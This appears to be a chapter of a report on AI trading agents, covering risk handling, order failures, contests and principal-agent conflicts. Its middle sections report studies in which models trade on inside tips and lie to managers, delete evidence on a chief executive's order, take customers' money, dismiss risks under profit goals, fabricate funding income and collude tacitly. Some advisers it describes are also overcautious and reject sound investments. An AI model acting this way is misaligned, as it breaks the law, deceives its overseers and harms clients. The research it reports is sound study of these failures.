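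Prompting the model to state the danger of liquidation didn't help. Agents worked out how far the price was from liquidation in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but they chose the same position sizes as when they hadn't. The exchange or simulation liquidated 5.8% of the positions opened with such a statement and 1.2% of the rest. Barton and colleagues attribute this difference to agents being more likely to state the distance when they were trading aggressively.

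#### Chance in the choice itself

The choice of trade also depends on chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Barton and colleagues gave three models the same recorded market situations and required them to trade. Over three repeats, Claude Fable 5 changed the asset or the direction of its bet in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%. The changes had no measurable effect on the quality of the trades, and a loosely worded strategy may allow several reasonable trades. But a single trade is weak evidence of how a model interprets an instruction, since a second run might have produced the opposite bet.

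### From a proposal to a filled order

In Terminal Pro, a program checked each proposed trade before submitting it and rejected any that involved a token not on the approved list, exceeded the balance, or exceeded a maximum size the user had set. The agent could not withdraw money. The program enforced the maximum, but the trade-size setting only guided the model through the prompt. A user who chose a small trade size but left the maximum high was therefore relying on the model to keep trades small.

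Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of submitted trades went through. That figure excludes proposals the program rejected, and it doesn't measure whether the trades were what users wanted. A purchase based on a deleted strategy would pass the program's checks and count as a success.

The order code can also carry out only part of a trade. During one 48-hour period in DXAP, 24 of 35 new positions opened without the automatic exit orders meant to protect them, because the system had reached a limit on such orders. In one comparison of models, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection reported success. An agent that relies on that report may act as though its positions are protected when they aren't.

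Even a correctly placed order may fill at a poor price when many agents buy at once. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active Terminal Pro accounts bought a token called FEET within an hour, at a peak rate of 441 purchases a minute. The agents did not communicate, but they saw the same market data, and each purchase added to the trading volume and price momentum that the others saw next. Earlier purchases pushed up the price that later buyers paid. None of the users had asked to buy as part of a group, and an agent following its own user's instructions could not know how many others were about to buy the same token.

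#### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, a software crash and a misread balance led an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde to give away its entire holding of a token. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* describes the incident in detail, based on an explanation by Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who created the bot. On 20 February, Pash announced that he had given the bot $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to make no mistakes. Its goal was to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the bot and gave the bot 5% of the supply. The bot began sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for help.

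Two days later, a user on X asked for 4 SOL, worth a little over $300, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The bot sent him its whole holding of about 52 million tokens. SolanaFloor valued them at $441,000, while Finder gives the bot's own figure of about $250,000. The recipient reportedly sold them within fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once.

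According to Pash, the name of one of the bot's tools exceeded a length limit, which crashed the bot's session before the system had saved its recent memory. After he restarted it, the bot still had its personality and long-term notes but had lost the information that it already owned millions of tokens. It bought a small amount to give away, checked its balance, mistook the 52 million tokens there for the new purchase, and sent them all.

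ForkLog (2026) reports another theory, from a user on X, that the bot meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread the decimal places and sent 1,000 times as many. Pash's explanation fits better, because under the decimal theory it would be a coincidence that the mistaken amount was also the bot's entire holding. Neither explanation involves a rival goal, and the bot gained nothing from the transfer. An instruction to make no mistakes couldn't have prevented the transfer, because it was correct according to the information the bot had. A $500 limit on each transfer, enforced by separate code, would have prevented it.

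### What the trading results show

The DXAP agents made money on a smaller share of their trades than human customers of the same exchange, Hyperliquid, but the gap could be due to luck. In the four days to 15 August, the agents profited on 41% of their round trips (a position opened and then closed), compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders. Both groups typically held positions for about two hours. The agents made only 353 round trips, against 16,009 by the retail traders. If the agents' round trips were independent, the margin of error on their figure would be about 5 percentage points. But trades made on the same day share the same market, and Barton and colleagues found that margins calculated this way were about 2.5 times too small. Correcting for this widens the margin to roughly 13 points, which is more than the 9-point gap.

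The comparison has other weaknesses. Most of the agents' trades were simulated, and the retail traders came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may not be typical of its customers. About 78% of the agents' positions were bets on rising prices, compared with 60% for the retail traders, so a few days of falling prices would have hurt the agents more.

The fleet also lost money over a longer period. From 8 June to 26 July, it lost $217,000, mostly on paper, and would have lost $148,000 even without trading fees. Barton and colleagues found no sign that the agents could predict prices. Some agents may have misread their users' instructions, but an agent that followed its instructions faithfully and couldn't predict prices could have lost money too.

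#### Alpha Arena

Nof1's Alpha Arena gave six different models the same instructions and $10,000 each in real money to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Every few minutes they received prices, technical indicators and their account details, but no news. Their goal was to make as much profit as possible.

Nof1's prompt encouraged the models to take large risks. In early tests, the models had traded so often that fees consumed their small gains, so Nof1 encouraged fewer, larger positions, introduced leverage and tied the size of each position to the model's stated confidence. But differences in confidence between models appeared unrelated to their results. Qwen models routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, so the rule could make one model bet more than another without better evidence.

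Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won the investing contest with a gain of 22.3%, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. DeepSeek also made a profit. The other four models lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 62%.

A single trade could change these rankings. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin for about $67,000, a position 6.5 times the size of its account. Bitcoin rose about 2.6% in less than 16 hours, for a paper gain of $1,756, or nearly 18% of the starting money. A fall of 1.5% would have triggered the planned exit and cost about $1,000. Just before the trade closed, the account was up 23%, more than the winner's final gain, but Claude finished with a loss two weeks later.

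As with the 20 long shots in the section on trading profit, luck alone can produce an impressive winner. Suppose six agents have no edge and trade independently, and each agent's account moves by about 5% on a typical day. Over 17 days, the best agent would gain more than 20% in about two contests out of three.

The next season, which lasted two weeks and ended in early December, had a different winner, a version of xAI's Grok. It gained an average of 12% and made money in all four of the season's competitions, according to ForkLog (2025). Those four results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the competitions ran at the same time and a single market trend could have helped Grok in all of them.

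The contests provide better evidence about trading habits, because each model makes thousands of decisions in two weeks. Nof1 found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on falling prices and that Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's. The same patterns appeared in trial runs before the first season. Like the tests of risk attitudes in the previous section, they suggest that a customer's choice of model affects her trades, at least when the instructions are similar and the model versions are the same. Neither season was long enough to show which model would make her more money.

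## Agents that break rules or misreport their trades

An agent can follow its instructions and raise its client's profit by breaking the law or one of the client's own rules, then hide this from the client. An agent can also misreport its trades when nobody seems to gain from the falsehood.

Suppose a customer's agent comes across confidential news of a takeover, buys shares in the target company and makes $10,000. If it tells her it bought the shares because the price chart looked strong, it is hiding the real reason. Another customer's agent reports $60 of interest that nobody paid, even though it had nothing to hide, since the true figure would have caused no trouble.

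Breaking a rule to raise the client's profit differs from the textbook principal-agent problem. The unskilled fund manager who sells options earns fees at his clients' expense, while the agent that trades on the takeover news is pursuing the goal its client gave it. The client can still lose from the trade. If there is a 5% chance that regulators trace it, and the penalty and legal costs would come to $300,000, the expected cost is $15,000. That exceeds her $10,000 profit, so the trade loses her $5,000 on average, although her account shows a gain. The trade also harms people outside the client-agent relationship, who sold the shares without knowing the news.

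Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, describe such an agent as choosing the action with the highest value of

U − λ × (1 if the action breaks a serious rule, 0 if not),

where U is how well the action achieves the task and λ is the weight the agent gives to the rule. If a lawful trade is worth 2 and the insider trade is worth 10, the agent breaks the rule whenever λ is below 8. A client who makes success seem more urgent raises U for the insider trade, so a rule that held under normal conditions may fail under pressure.

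Wang and colleagues tested ten models in simulated dilemmas from four fields, including finance, and most broke rules in more than 65% of runs. In one finance example, the violation was disguising high-risk investment schemes as "hypothetical studies". But a program had rewritten each scenario until the conflict was sharp enough, and half of the available actions were violations, so the rates don't show how often agents would break rules in ordinary work.

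### The insider-trading experiment

*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, 2023) introduced the experiment that several later studies build on. A language model manages a portfolio at a simulated trading firm that is under pressure to perform. The model receives a tip about an unannounced merger, decides whether to trade, and then explains its decision to its manager, who may ask directly whether it knew about the merger.

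According to *Chat Bankman-Fried?* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2025), the model disobeyed its instructions and traded on the tip to make money for the firm when it had the right incentives, such as a small risk of getting caught. It then hid this from the firm by denying that it had used inside information when asked to explain its strategy.

In a forum post announcing *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a team member wrote that their first attempts to replicate the illegal trading result had failed. They later got models to break financial rules, but their paper used a different scenario and did not test deception. The early failures suggest that the behaviour depends on details of the set-up.

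#### One agent or a team of three

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reuses the insider-trading scenario to compare single agents with teams. Each team consists of three copies of the same model. One gathers information, the second recommends a strategy, and the third decides on the trade and reports to the manager. The prompts never tell the agents to trade on the tip or to hide it, and the public recommendation is to hold the shares.

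Onyame and colleagues tested seven models under four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", and five kinds of pressure. They ran each combination 100 times with single agents and 100 times with teams, for 14,000 runs of each type. The table shows how often the agents traded on the tip.

| Pressure | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to the firm's survival | 41.5% | 95.6% |
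| Low risk of detection | 45.4% | 67.5% |
| High risk of detection | 22.1% | 61.5% |
| Weak earlier refusal | 35.0% | 57.0% |
| Strong earlier refusal | 33.1% | 59.7% |
| All conditions | 35.4% | 68.2% |

A higher risk of detection halved the rate for single agents but made little difference for teams. The threat of detection may therefore be much less effective at keeping agents within the law when a firm divides the work among several of them.

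Teams and single agents both filed deceptive reports after about 91% of their illegal trades, and they kept up nearly all of those deceptions when the manager asked directly. Teams lied in twice as many runs overall (62% against 31%), mainly because they made twice as many illegal trades.

In one run, Llama-3.1-70B wrote in its private reasoning that it had used inside information and needed to avoid revealing it. It then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted the opportunity in market trends. This is stronger evidence of concealment than a false report alone, because the model had just acknowledged using inside information.

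Instructions also made a large difference. Single agents maintained a lie under questioning in 7% of runs with the ethical instructions and 60% with the ruthless ones. For teams, the figures were 37% and 83%. But ethical instructions did little to restrain teams when the firm's survival was at stake. Teams then maintained a lie in 80% of runs, compared with about 9% for single agents.

The increase seen in teams may come from how their roles were divided rather than from working together. Each team's first agent had the job of passing on relevant public and private market signals, which could make the tip look like ordinary material to the next agent. An agent working alone had no colleague passing it the tip as part of the work. Rerunning the teams with an instruction to withhold confidential information would show how much the division of roles matters.

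#### Training for honesty

Onyame and colleagues also tried to reduce the deception without training the models on any trading examples. In the first stage, they trained each model on general examples of honest answers, such as admitting an earlier lie. In the second, a smaller model with the same kind of training guided each original model's word choices as it wrote its own answers. The share of team runs with a lie that persisted under questioning fell from 62% to 30% after the first stage and 15% after the second.

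The first stage also cut the share of runs in which teams traded illegally from 68% to 37%. The second stage did not always help. In one set of runs with a high risk of detection, it raised the rate of illegal trades by a team of small Llama models from 15% to 20%, though this was still well below the overall rate without training.

The seven models were versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek released in 2024 and early 2025. The results show that the problem is not limited to one model, but the rates may be very different for newer ones. An automated judge classified the runs, and a human checked 700 of them and agreed with the judge on all of them.

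### Using customers' money

In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (first version November 2024), Biancotti and colleagues at the Bank of Italy based their scenario on the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its chief executive, Samuel Bankman-Fried, had used customers' deposits to cover losses at a trading firm he owned.

In an experiment by Biancotti and colleagues, the model plays the chief executive of a firm that trades seashells for its customers. The researchers tell the model that all the money and shells belong to the customers, and that the firm may use them only to carry out customers' orders. The firm has debts, and the model has to decide whether to repay them with customers' money. The researchers used invented names and left out cryptocurrency so that models would be less likely to copy accounts of FTX in their training data.

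Biancotti and colleagues tested twelve models and found large differences between them. Only a minority behaved ethically when the prompt contained no explicit constraints. Most took the money more often when the prompt described large potential gains and less often when it described punishment by regulators. Changing the chief executive's stated tolerance for risk also changed how often models took the money, in the direction economic theory predicts.

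Most models became less careful with customers' money when the prompt mentioned that the firm might carry out internal audits. Biancotti and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the models expected the auditors to check profitability rather than legality. A firm could test this by stating in the prompt that auditors will check whether customers' money is still there.

### Models told to protect profit

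Many firms would tell an agent to maximise profit, though clients rarely tell one to be ruthless. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether an instruction to maximise profit changes how models report risks. Eight models reviewed company documents that each contained an ambiguous warning sign, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, and a reassuring explanation from an expert at the company. Some prompts added a paragraph that made profitability the primary objective but also warned the model against missing serious risks.

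Models recommended telling the board in 74% of cases without the paragraph and 61% with it. With the paragraph, they also rated the same risks as less severe, and the share of judgements that accepted the reassurance and dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points. The models had not overlooked the risk, since nearly all their written reasoning still mentioned it. They more often cited the cost to the company as a reason to dismiss the warning, and less often argued that investigating now would be cheaper than a later accident.

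For a client, this resembles hidden information, because she sees only the warnings that the agent passes on, and an instruction about profit has changed which ones it passes on. But a lenient judgement was not necessarily wrong, because So chose documents that a competent reviewer could judge either way. The result shows that the instruction shifted the models' judgement, but it doesn't show that 14 in every 100 boards missed a real danger because of it.

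It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on profit itself. In a follow-up with four models, an instruction to maximise profit raised the share of risk-dismissing judgements by 8.3 percentage points, but an instruction calling for "sound business judgment" raised it by 7.2. An instruction to prioritise safety had almost no effect. Asking for both profit and safety raised the share by 6.4 points, just short of conventional statistical significance, so adding a safety instruction to a profit goal may not undo the shift.

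The effect also varied widely between models. The paragraph raised risk-dismissing judgements by more than 15 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model.

#### An order to destroy evidence

In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) put 16 models under much stronger pressure. Each acted as a monitoring agent at a fictional cryptocurrency trading firm, with instructions to protect the firm's profitability and obey its chief executive. The agent read messages suggesting that the chief executive had committed fraud and harmed an employee who planned to report it. The chief executive then ordered the agent to delete the employee's messages. Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model in January 2026.

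The agents deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. In 85 of these, their written reasoning showed that they recognised evidence of a crime. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, deleted evidence every time. Gemini 3 Pro did so nine times out of ten.

Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2) never deleted evidence. GPT-5.2 also tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs, while the other three usually only refused. Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking each deleted evidence in half of their runs.

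Knowing which company made a model does not reliably predict how it will behave. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 always deleted the evidence, while its o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. In So's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly responded to the profit instruction, but in Rivasseau's study it followed every order to delete evidence.

Rivasseau's scenario tests obedience more than initiative, because the chief executive asked for the deletion and the agent's prompt already included an instruction to remove messages that could create liability. Obeying him may also mean acting against the firm whose profits the agent is supposed to protect, since shareholders would usually want to know that their chief executive had committed fraud.

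#### Warning clients about fraud

Language models can also protect a client who is about to make a bad investment. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared seven models with 1,201 members of the public, all acting as financial advisers. The investments ranged from an ordinary index fund to schemes that promised impossible returns. Some clients asked for an honest assessment, and others had already made clear that they were keen to invest.

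People endorsed the fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time in their first reply, while the models never did. A client's enthusiasm did not weaken the models' first warnings. When the client pressed further, 16% to 26% of people said they had stopped warning about the fraud, depending on the investment and the client's first message. The models stopped in at most 8% of cases.

The comparison partly reflects the models' greater general caution. They endorsed only 44% of the low-risk, legitimate investments, while people endorsed 78%. An adviser that discourages almost everything will rarely endorse a fraud, but it may also keep clients out of sound investments. The models did distinguish fraudulent investments from legitimate ones, though, and gave almost no warnings about the legitimate funds.

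Results again varied by model. Powdthavee scored warnings from 0 to 5. When the client pushed back, GPT-4o mini's score fell by an average of 2.3 points, while Claude's and Gemini's rose slightly. Gemini gave weaker warnings about medium-risk investments from the start. None of the models was rewarded for a sale, and the human advisers were not professionals. The study therefore gives reason to trust a model's advice about an obvious fraud, but no reason to expect equally trustworthy advice from an agent with a profit target or a commission.

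### Objections to simulated misconduct

Critics can object that these scenarios are contrived. An agent trading for a retail customer will rarely receive a tip about a secret merger, and it will almost never read messages from an injured whistleblower. Researchers design the scenarios so that breaking a rule is one of few ways to succeed. A model that breaks a rule in 40% of such runs might break one in very few of its real trades.

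This objection is strong against reading the rates as forecasts but weaker against comparisons that change only one thing, because both sides share the same artificial story. So's experiment also used the kinds of documents and instructions that companies already give to models. He repeated it in five other industries, including investment management, and the average shift there was larger, at 12 percentage points. Low rates can also matter when many people use agents. If 150,000 agents each had one chance a year to profit from a serious violation and took it 1% of the time, they would commit 1,500 violations a year.

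Models may also recognise a test, as Rivasseau acknowledges. If they behave better when they suspect one, the four perfect records in his study could overstate how safe those models are. But a model might instead treat the story as fiction and play a corrupt employee, which would make the results look too alarming.

Comparing conditions does not fully solve the problem that the model may suspect it is being tested. A threat to the firm's survival makes a scenario more dramatic, and possibly more like a test, so the model's suspicion may change along with the pressure. Researchers could reduce this problem by placing the tip among hundreds of routine messages and making every version equally dramatic.

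Biancotti and colleagues recommend combining simulations with studies of what happens inside a model. Researchers at Anthropic have identified patterns of activity in a version of Claude that correspond to particular concepts, some related to lying and deception. In principle, an examiner could check whether such patterns appear when a model explains a trade. Biancotti and colleagues caution that this research is still early and that outsiders often lack the access it requires.

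### False accounts in live use

The records of the two DX fleets come from agents that real users set up, so they avoid some of the problems with invented scenarios. Barton and colleagues found that agents in both fleets made things up.

Some DXAP agents reported income from funding payments, although the simulated accounts paid none. If a position has lost $40 and the agent reports $60 of funding income, the user will think she is $20 ahead. The agent may also keep the position open to collect payments that will never arrive.

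The agents had no evident reason to deceive anyone about funding. Real contracts on Hyperliquid pay it, and a model that had read about them could easily assume that the simulated ones did too. Showing agents the actual funding paid, even when it is zero, might prevent this error. Penalizing dishonesty would help less if the agent believes what it reports.

In Terminal Pro, the fleet that traded real cryptocurrency, the share of trades whose explanations contained fabricated claims fell from 13.3% to 6.1% over three weeks. The fleet used the same model throughout, so the fall was not due to a better model. Changes in the market, in users' instructions or in which accounts were still trading could have contributed.

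Agents fabricated much more often when they decided not to trade. Between 41% and 54% of those decisions contained fabrication, and this share did not keep falling. This suggests that the model was making up reasons to complete its explanation, whether or not there was anything to hide. If the agents had been covering up bad trades, fabrication should have been more common when they traded.

A false explanation of a trade can harm a user even if the trade was sound. If an agent says it sold because her instructions set a 10% loss limit, when she never set one, she may spend time rewriting instructions that had no part in the sale. Barton and colleagues' rule for their own research is to ignore what agents say about their profits and reconstruct the results from completed orders. That corrects the figures, but order records can't show why an agent made a trade.

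### Collusion that nobody ordered

Trading agents can also harm other people without breaking an instruction or giving a false report. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several well-informed traders used reinforcement learning to maximise their own profits. The programs learned what economists call *tacit collusion*. They traded less aggressively than competitors normally would, and so earned higher profits, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

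Clara and David, the two investors in the section on what replaces pay, would each gain more if both their agents sold fewer shares. When the agents compete, each sells 20,000 shares at $80 and gains $400,000. If each sold only 15,000, the price would rise to $90 and each would gain $450,000. The agents in the earlier example did not reach this outcome because each treated the other's sales as fixed.

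An agent that also uses past prices can learn to limit its sales. Suppose Clara's agent breaks the pattern and sells 22,500 shares one week. The price falls to $82.50 and she gains $506,250, which is $56,250 more than usual. David's agent responds to the lower price by selling 20,000 shares a week for the next month. Once Clara's agent also sells 20,000 a week, each of them earns $50,000 less per week than before. Two such weeks cost Clara more than the extra $56,250 she gained, so her agent learns not to sell extra shares.

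Collusion through retaliation requires prices that reveal what the other agent did. If many other people's orders push the price around at random, David's agent can't tell whether Clara's agent sold more. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that agents can also collude without retaliation. If an agent tries selling more in a week when the price happens to fall, it may conclude that the strategy is bad and stop trying it, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. If it overrates a cautious strategy, it does correct the mistake, because it keeps using the strategy and sees the results. When all the agents learn this way, they can all end up trading too cautiously and earning more as a result.

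Clara and David both gain from the collusion, so neither bears an agency cost. The buyers lose because they pay $10 more per share and can buy fewer shares. Other investors also lose if informed traders hold back, because prices then reflect less of what those traders know. Clara could not discover any of this by checking her agent's reports, which would be accurate and show higher profits.

The traders in the simulation were simple learning programs that repeated the same market a very large number of times, so the result is more relevant to firms whose algorithms trade against each other continuously than to a customer whose language model places a few orders a week.

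## Brokers, model providers and other parties with a stake in the agent

Several parties can usually influence the trades a customer's agent makes, and they earn their money in different ways. When a Robinhood customer sets up an agent in the app, she writes the request, Robinhood supplies the software around the model, and OpenAI or another laboratory has trained the model. Employees at either company may later change how the agent works.

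Economists call this *common agency*: one agent serves several principals who want different things. Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, and a program at her broker chooses where to send the order. One trading venue would sell her the shares at $20.00 each. Another would charge $20.01 and pay the broker $4 for the order, so using it costs her $10. The program picks the venue with the highest value of

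broker's payment − w × customer's extra cost,

where w is the weight it gives to the customer. If w is 0.3, her $10 counts as only $3, and the broker's $4 outweighs it. The program sends the order to the dearer venue whenever w is below 0.4. A broker that owns the dearer venue has a similar incentive, because it keeps the venue's profit.

If the customer paid the broker $5 to use the cheaper venue, she would be $5 better off and the broker $1 better off. But she would have to know about the payment and the better price, and $10 is hardly worth the trouble of finding out. The venue and the broker handle many orders together, so they have good reason to negotiate.

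### The cash in Schwab's robo-adviser

A *robo-adviser* is software that builds and manages a portfolio for a customer. Most charge an advisory fee, according to the legal news site LexBlog, but Schwab Intelligent Portfolios did not. It kept a fixed share of each account in cash at Schwab's own bank, which lent the money out at a higher rate than it paid the customers. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel, Schwab had made almost $46 million in profit from the difference by 2018.

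Schwab told customers that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. According to *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), a press release from the SEC, the American securities regulator, the company's own analyses showed that the cash would make customers less money under most market conditions for the same amount of risk. The SEC found that Schwab failed to disclose this from March 2015 to November 2018. According to Seward & Kissel's description of the order, management had set the cash share in advance to reach minimum revenue targets. The software could optimise only the rest of the portfolio, so a customer who checked its calculations might have found no errors.

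Suppose a $100,000 account holds $10,000 in cash, on which the bank earns 2.5 percentage points more than it pays the customer, or $250 a year. If an equally risky portfolio with less cash would have earned her $400 more, she would have been $150 better off paying an explicit $250 fee for that portfolio. She cannot make that comparison if the adviser tells her the service is free.

Three Schwab subsidiaries settled in June 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. They agreed to pay the harmed clients $187 million, of which about $52 million was profits and interest and $135 million was a penalty. This was about four times what Schwab had earned from the cash. Leaving aside legal costs and lost reputation, a firm that expected to pay this much would still gain on average from such a scheme if its chance of being caught was below one in four. The SEC later proposed a rule on conflicts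 of interest in this kind of software.

Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program* still lists the cash as a required feature, with an interest rate of 3.21% from June 2026. Schwab sets the rate each month to match the yield on one of its money market funds. Its statement on the settlement told customers that it earns income from the cash, so they can now weigh that cost against another adviser's fee, but they still cannot use the service without holding the cash.

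### Altered models at Two Sigma

The people who maintain an automated system can also have a stake in its output. Jian Wu built forecasting models at Two Sigma, an investment firm that uses such models to trade for its clients. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu secretly altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. The SEC alleges that he presented the models' forecasts as unique when his changes had made them largely copy other Two Sigma models.

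A copied forecast can do harm even if the original is good. Suppose a firm averages the forecasts of three models whose errors are independent and equally large. The average has one third of the error variance of a single model. If the third model instead secretly copies the first, the first model's forecast gets two thirds of the weight, and the error variance rises to five ninths of a single model's. The firm still believes it has three independent forecasts, so it may bet more heavily than it should.

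The SEC alleges that the changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, costing some clients at least $165 million, which the firm repaid. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York puts Wu's inflated year-end pay at about $23 million. It also accuses him of testing models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and of making further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm discovered his conduct. The firm fired him in 2024.

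Prosecutors charged Wu with money laundering and two kinds of fraud, and each count carries up to 20 years in prison. He was a fugitive when they announced the indictment on 11 September 2025. In a separate civil suit, the SEC seeks a penalty, the return of his gains and a ban on him working with investment advisers. The allegations in both cases were unproven at that point.

If the allegations are true, the conflict of interest lay in the pay of the man who could change the models' parameters, not in the models, which only computed forecasts from those parameters. Two Sigma's approval process covered the models as he submitted them, but he allegedly changed them after their release. A customer with an LLM agent is in a weaker position, since she has no approval process and the provider may change the model or the system prompt without telling her.

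### Agents billed by computation

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and providers often bill by the token. A firm that sells research to investors can pay a model company for tokens and charge its client for the result. The client sees the research but not which model produced it or how much work the model did. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) points out that under per-token billing, the seller has an incentive to make the model write too much and to secretly substitute a cheaper model.

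Sreenivas and Larson analyse a contract that pays the seller a share of the value of the work instead. In their model, the accuracy of the work depends on the number of tokens x according to

accuracy = M × (1 − e^(−k(x − b))),

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, k is how quickly it gets there, and b is the number of tokens it uses before it gets any answers right. Below b, accuracy is zero. Each extra token helps less than the one before.

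Sreenivas and Larson estimated these figures for six small, publicly available models on two sets of test questions. On mathematics problems, the smaller of two Llama models levelled off at 50% accuracy and the larger at 82%. If each percentage point of accuracy is worth $1 to the client, Sreenivas and Larson's assumptions put the seller's cost per token at half a cent for the smaller model and 2 cents for the larger.

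Suppose first that the client pays 2.5 cents a token, whichever model the seller uses. The seller makes 2 cents a token with the smaller model and half a cent with the larger, so it uses the smaller one and generates long answers. Doubling the text from 700 to 1,400 tokens raises the client's bill from $17.50 to $35, while accuracy rises from about 47% to 50%.

If the client pays the seller a share of the value, the seller picks the model and the number of tokens that maximize its profit. The table uses the fitted figures for the two Llama models.

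| Seller's share | Model the seller uses | Tokens | Accuracy | Value the client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | smaller | 510 | 43% | $37 |
| 23% | smaller | 610 | 46% | $35 |
| 36% | smaller | 690 | 47% | $30 |
| 37% | larger | 590 | 71% | $44 |
| 50% | larger | 660 | 74% | $37 |

The seller switches from the smaller model to the larger one when its share reaches about 36.7%. Below this *switching threshold*, a larger share buys only a few more tokens from the smaller model, so the client pays more for almost the same work. Just above it, accuracy jumps by 23 percentage points but the number of tokens falls, so a client who judged effort by token count would wrongly conclude that effort had fallen.

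If the seller had only one model, the best share for the client to offer would be √(c/(M × k)), where c is the cost of a token. For the larger model this is 23%. But if she offered 23%, the seller would use the smaller model, which is more profitable for the seller at that share. She does best by offering about 37%, just enough to make the seller switch to the larger model, and keeps about $44. If the seller's choices weren't hidden and she could dictate the model and the number of tokens and pay only their cost, she would keep about $62.

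Some sellers would not switch to a more accurate model even if they received the full value of the work. On the same problems, a small DeepSeek model can reach 75% accuracy, but it uses almost 1,000 tokens before it gets anything right. With the costs that Sreenivas and Larson assumed, a seller would prefer it to the small Llama model only if the client paid 133% of what the work was worth. The client loses nothing when the seller stays with Llama, because the extra accuracy is worth less than the extra computation costs.

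Sreenivas and Larson also tested whether the two sides could find these terms by trial and error. A learning program in the seller's role chose models and token budgets over 2,000 rounds of real test questions. On the mathematics problems, it learned to switch between the Llama models at a share of 41%, and in most other pairings its threshold was also within about 15% of the predicted one. A second program, in the client's role, then tried different shares and settled close to the best one over 3,000 rounds, which would take 19 years for a customer who made three requests a week.

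The contract also depends on the client being able to measure accuracy at no cost. She can look up the correct answer to a mathematics problem, but the profit on a recommended stock depends heavily on luck. Paying a share of that profit would bring back the problems of performance fees. Paying for scored forecasts would work better, provided the client collects enough of them to tell good research from bad.

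### Loyalty to the customer or the deployer

A human agent owes her client a legal duty of loyalty, so she may not profit secretly from the work. If a client sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and the agent finds them for $9,000, she may not bill $10,000 and keep the difference. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) uses this example to explain that a client doesn't have to list every conflict of interest in advance, because the duty covers cases the instructions leave out.

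An AI agent can fall short of this standard while doing exactly what the customer asked. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $450 and $425, and buys it for $450 because the company that deploys the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user gets the item within her limit and may never learn about the cheaper offer.

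The same thing could happen with investments. Suppose a customer asks for a fund that follows the American stock market and charges less than 0.2% a year. The agent buys one that charges 0.15% and that pays the broker a commission, although an identical fund charges 0.03%. In an account of $1,700, the difference is about $2 a year, which few people would notice. Across 150,000 such accounts, it is about $300,000 a year.

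The deployer can make an agent favour its partners by adding a line to the system prompt. Riedl and Desai cite the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025, which rank the user's instructions below those of the platform and the developer. A model following this ranking could favour the deployer's partners even if the user had asked for the best price. The ranking can also protect the user, since a spending limit set by the platform should hold even if a web page the agent reads contains instructions to spend more.

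The company that trained the model can influence the agent's choice without making a deal with anyone. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that buys from the more expensive of two sellers because that seller opposes animal cruelty, which the model learned to value in training. The user might approve, but she did not choose to pay extra for this.

Riedl and Desai recommend training agents to be loyal to the user except where that would break the law. The developer must then decide whom the agent works for. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers similar products from the company it represents. Shop assistants normally do the same. But a customer who opens a trading agent in her broker's app may think she has hired an adviser, while the broker may regard the agent as part of its sales staff.

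### Leaks to the other side of a deal

An agent can also fail its client when no company behind it gains. A model trained to be helpful and honest may answer a seller's questions as openly as its own client's. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 told a landlord about its client's budget and lease constraints during a simulated rental negotiation. In simulated financial advice, the model changed its recommendations in response to made-up endorsements and false urgency.

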